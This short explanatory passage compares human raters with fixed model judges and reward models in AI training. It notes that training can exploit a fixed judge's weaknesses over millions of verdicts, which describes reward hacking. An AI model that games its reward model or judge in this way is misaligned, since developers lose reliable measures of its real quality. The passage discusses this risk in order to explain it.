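People may resist this pressure differently. A model judge stays fixed and can give millions of verdicts, so training has many chances to exploit its weaknesses. People give far fewer verdicts and can change their minds when someone shows them a mistake. But developers who use human feedback often train against a reward model fitted to people's choices, and that reward model is as fixed as a model judge.
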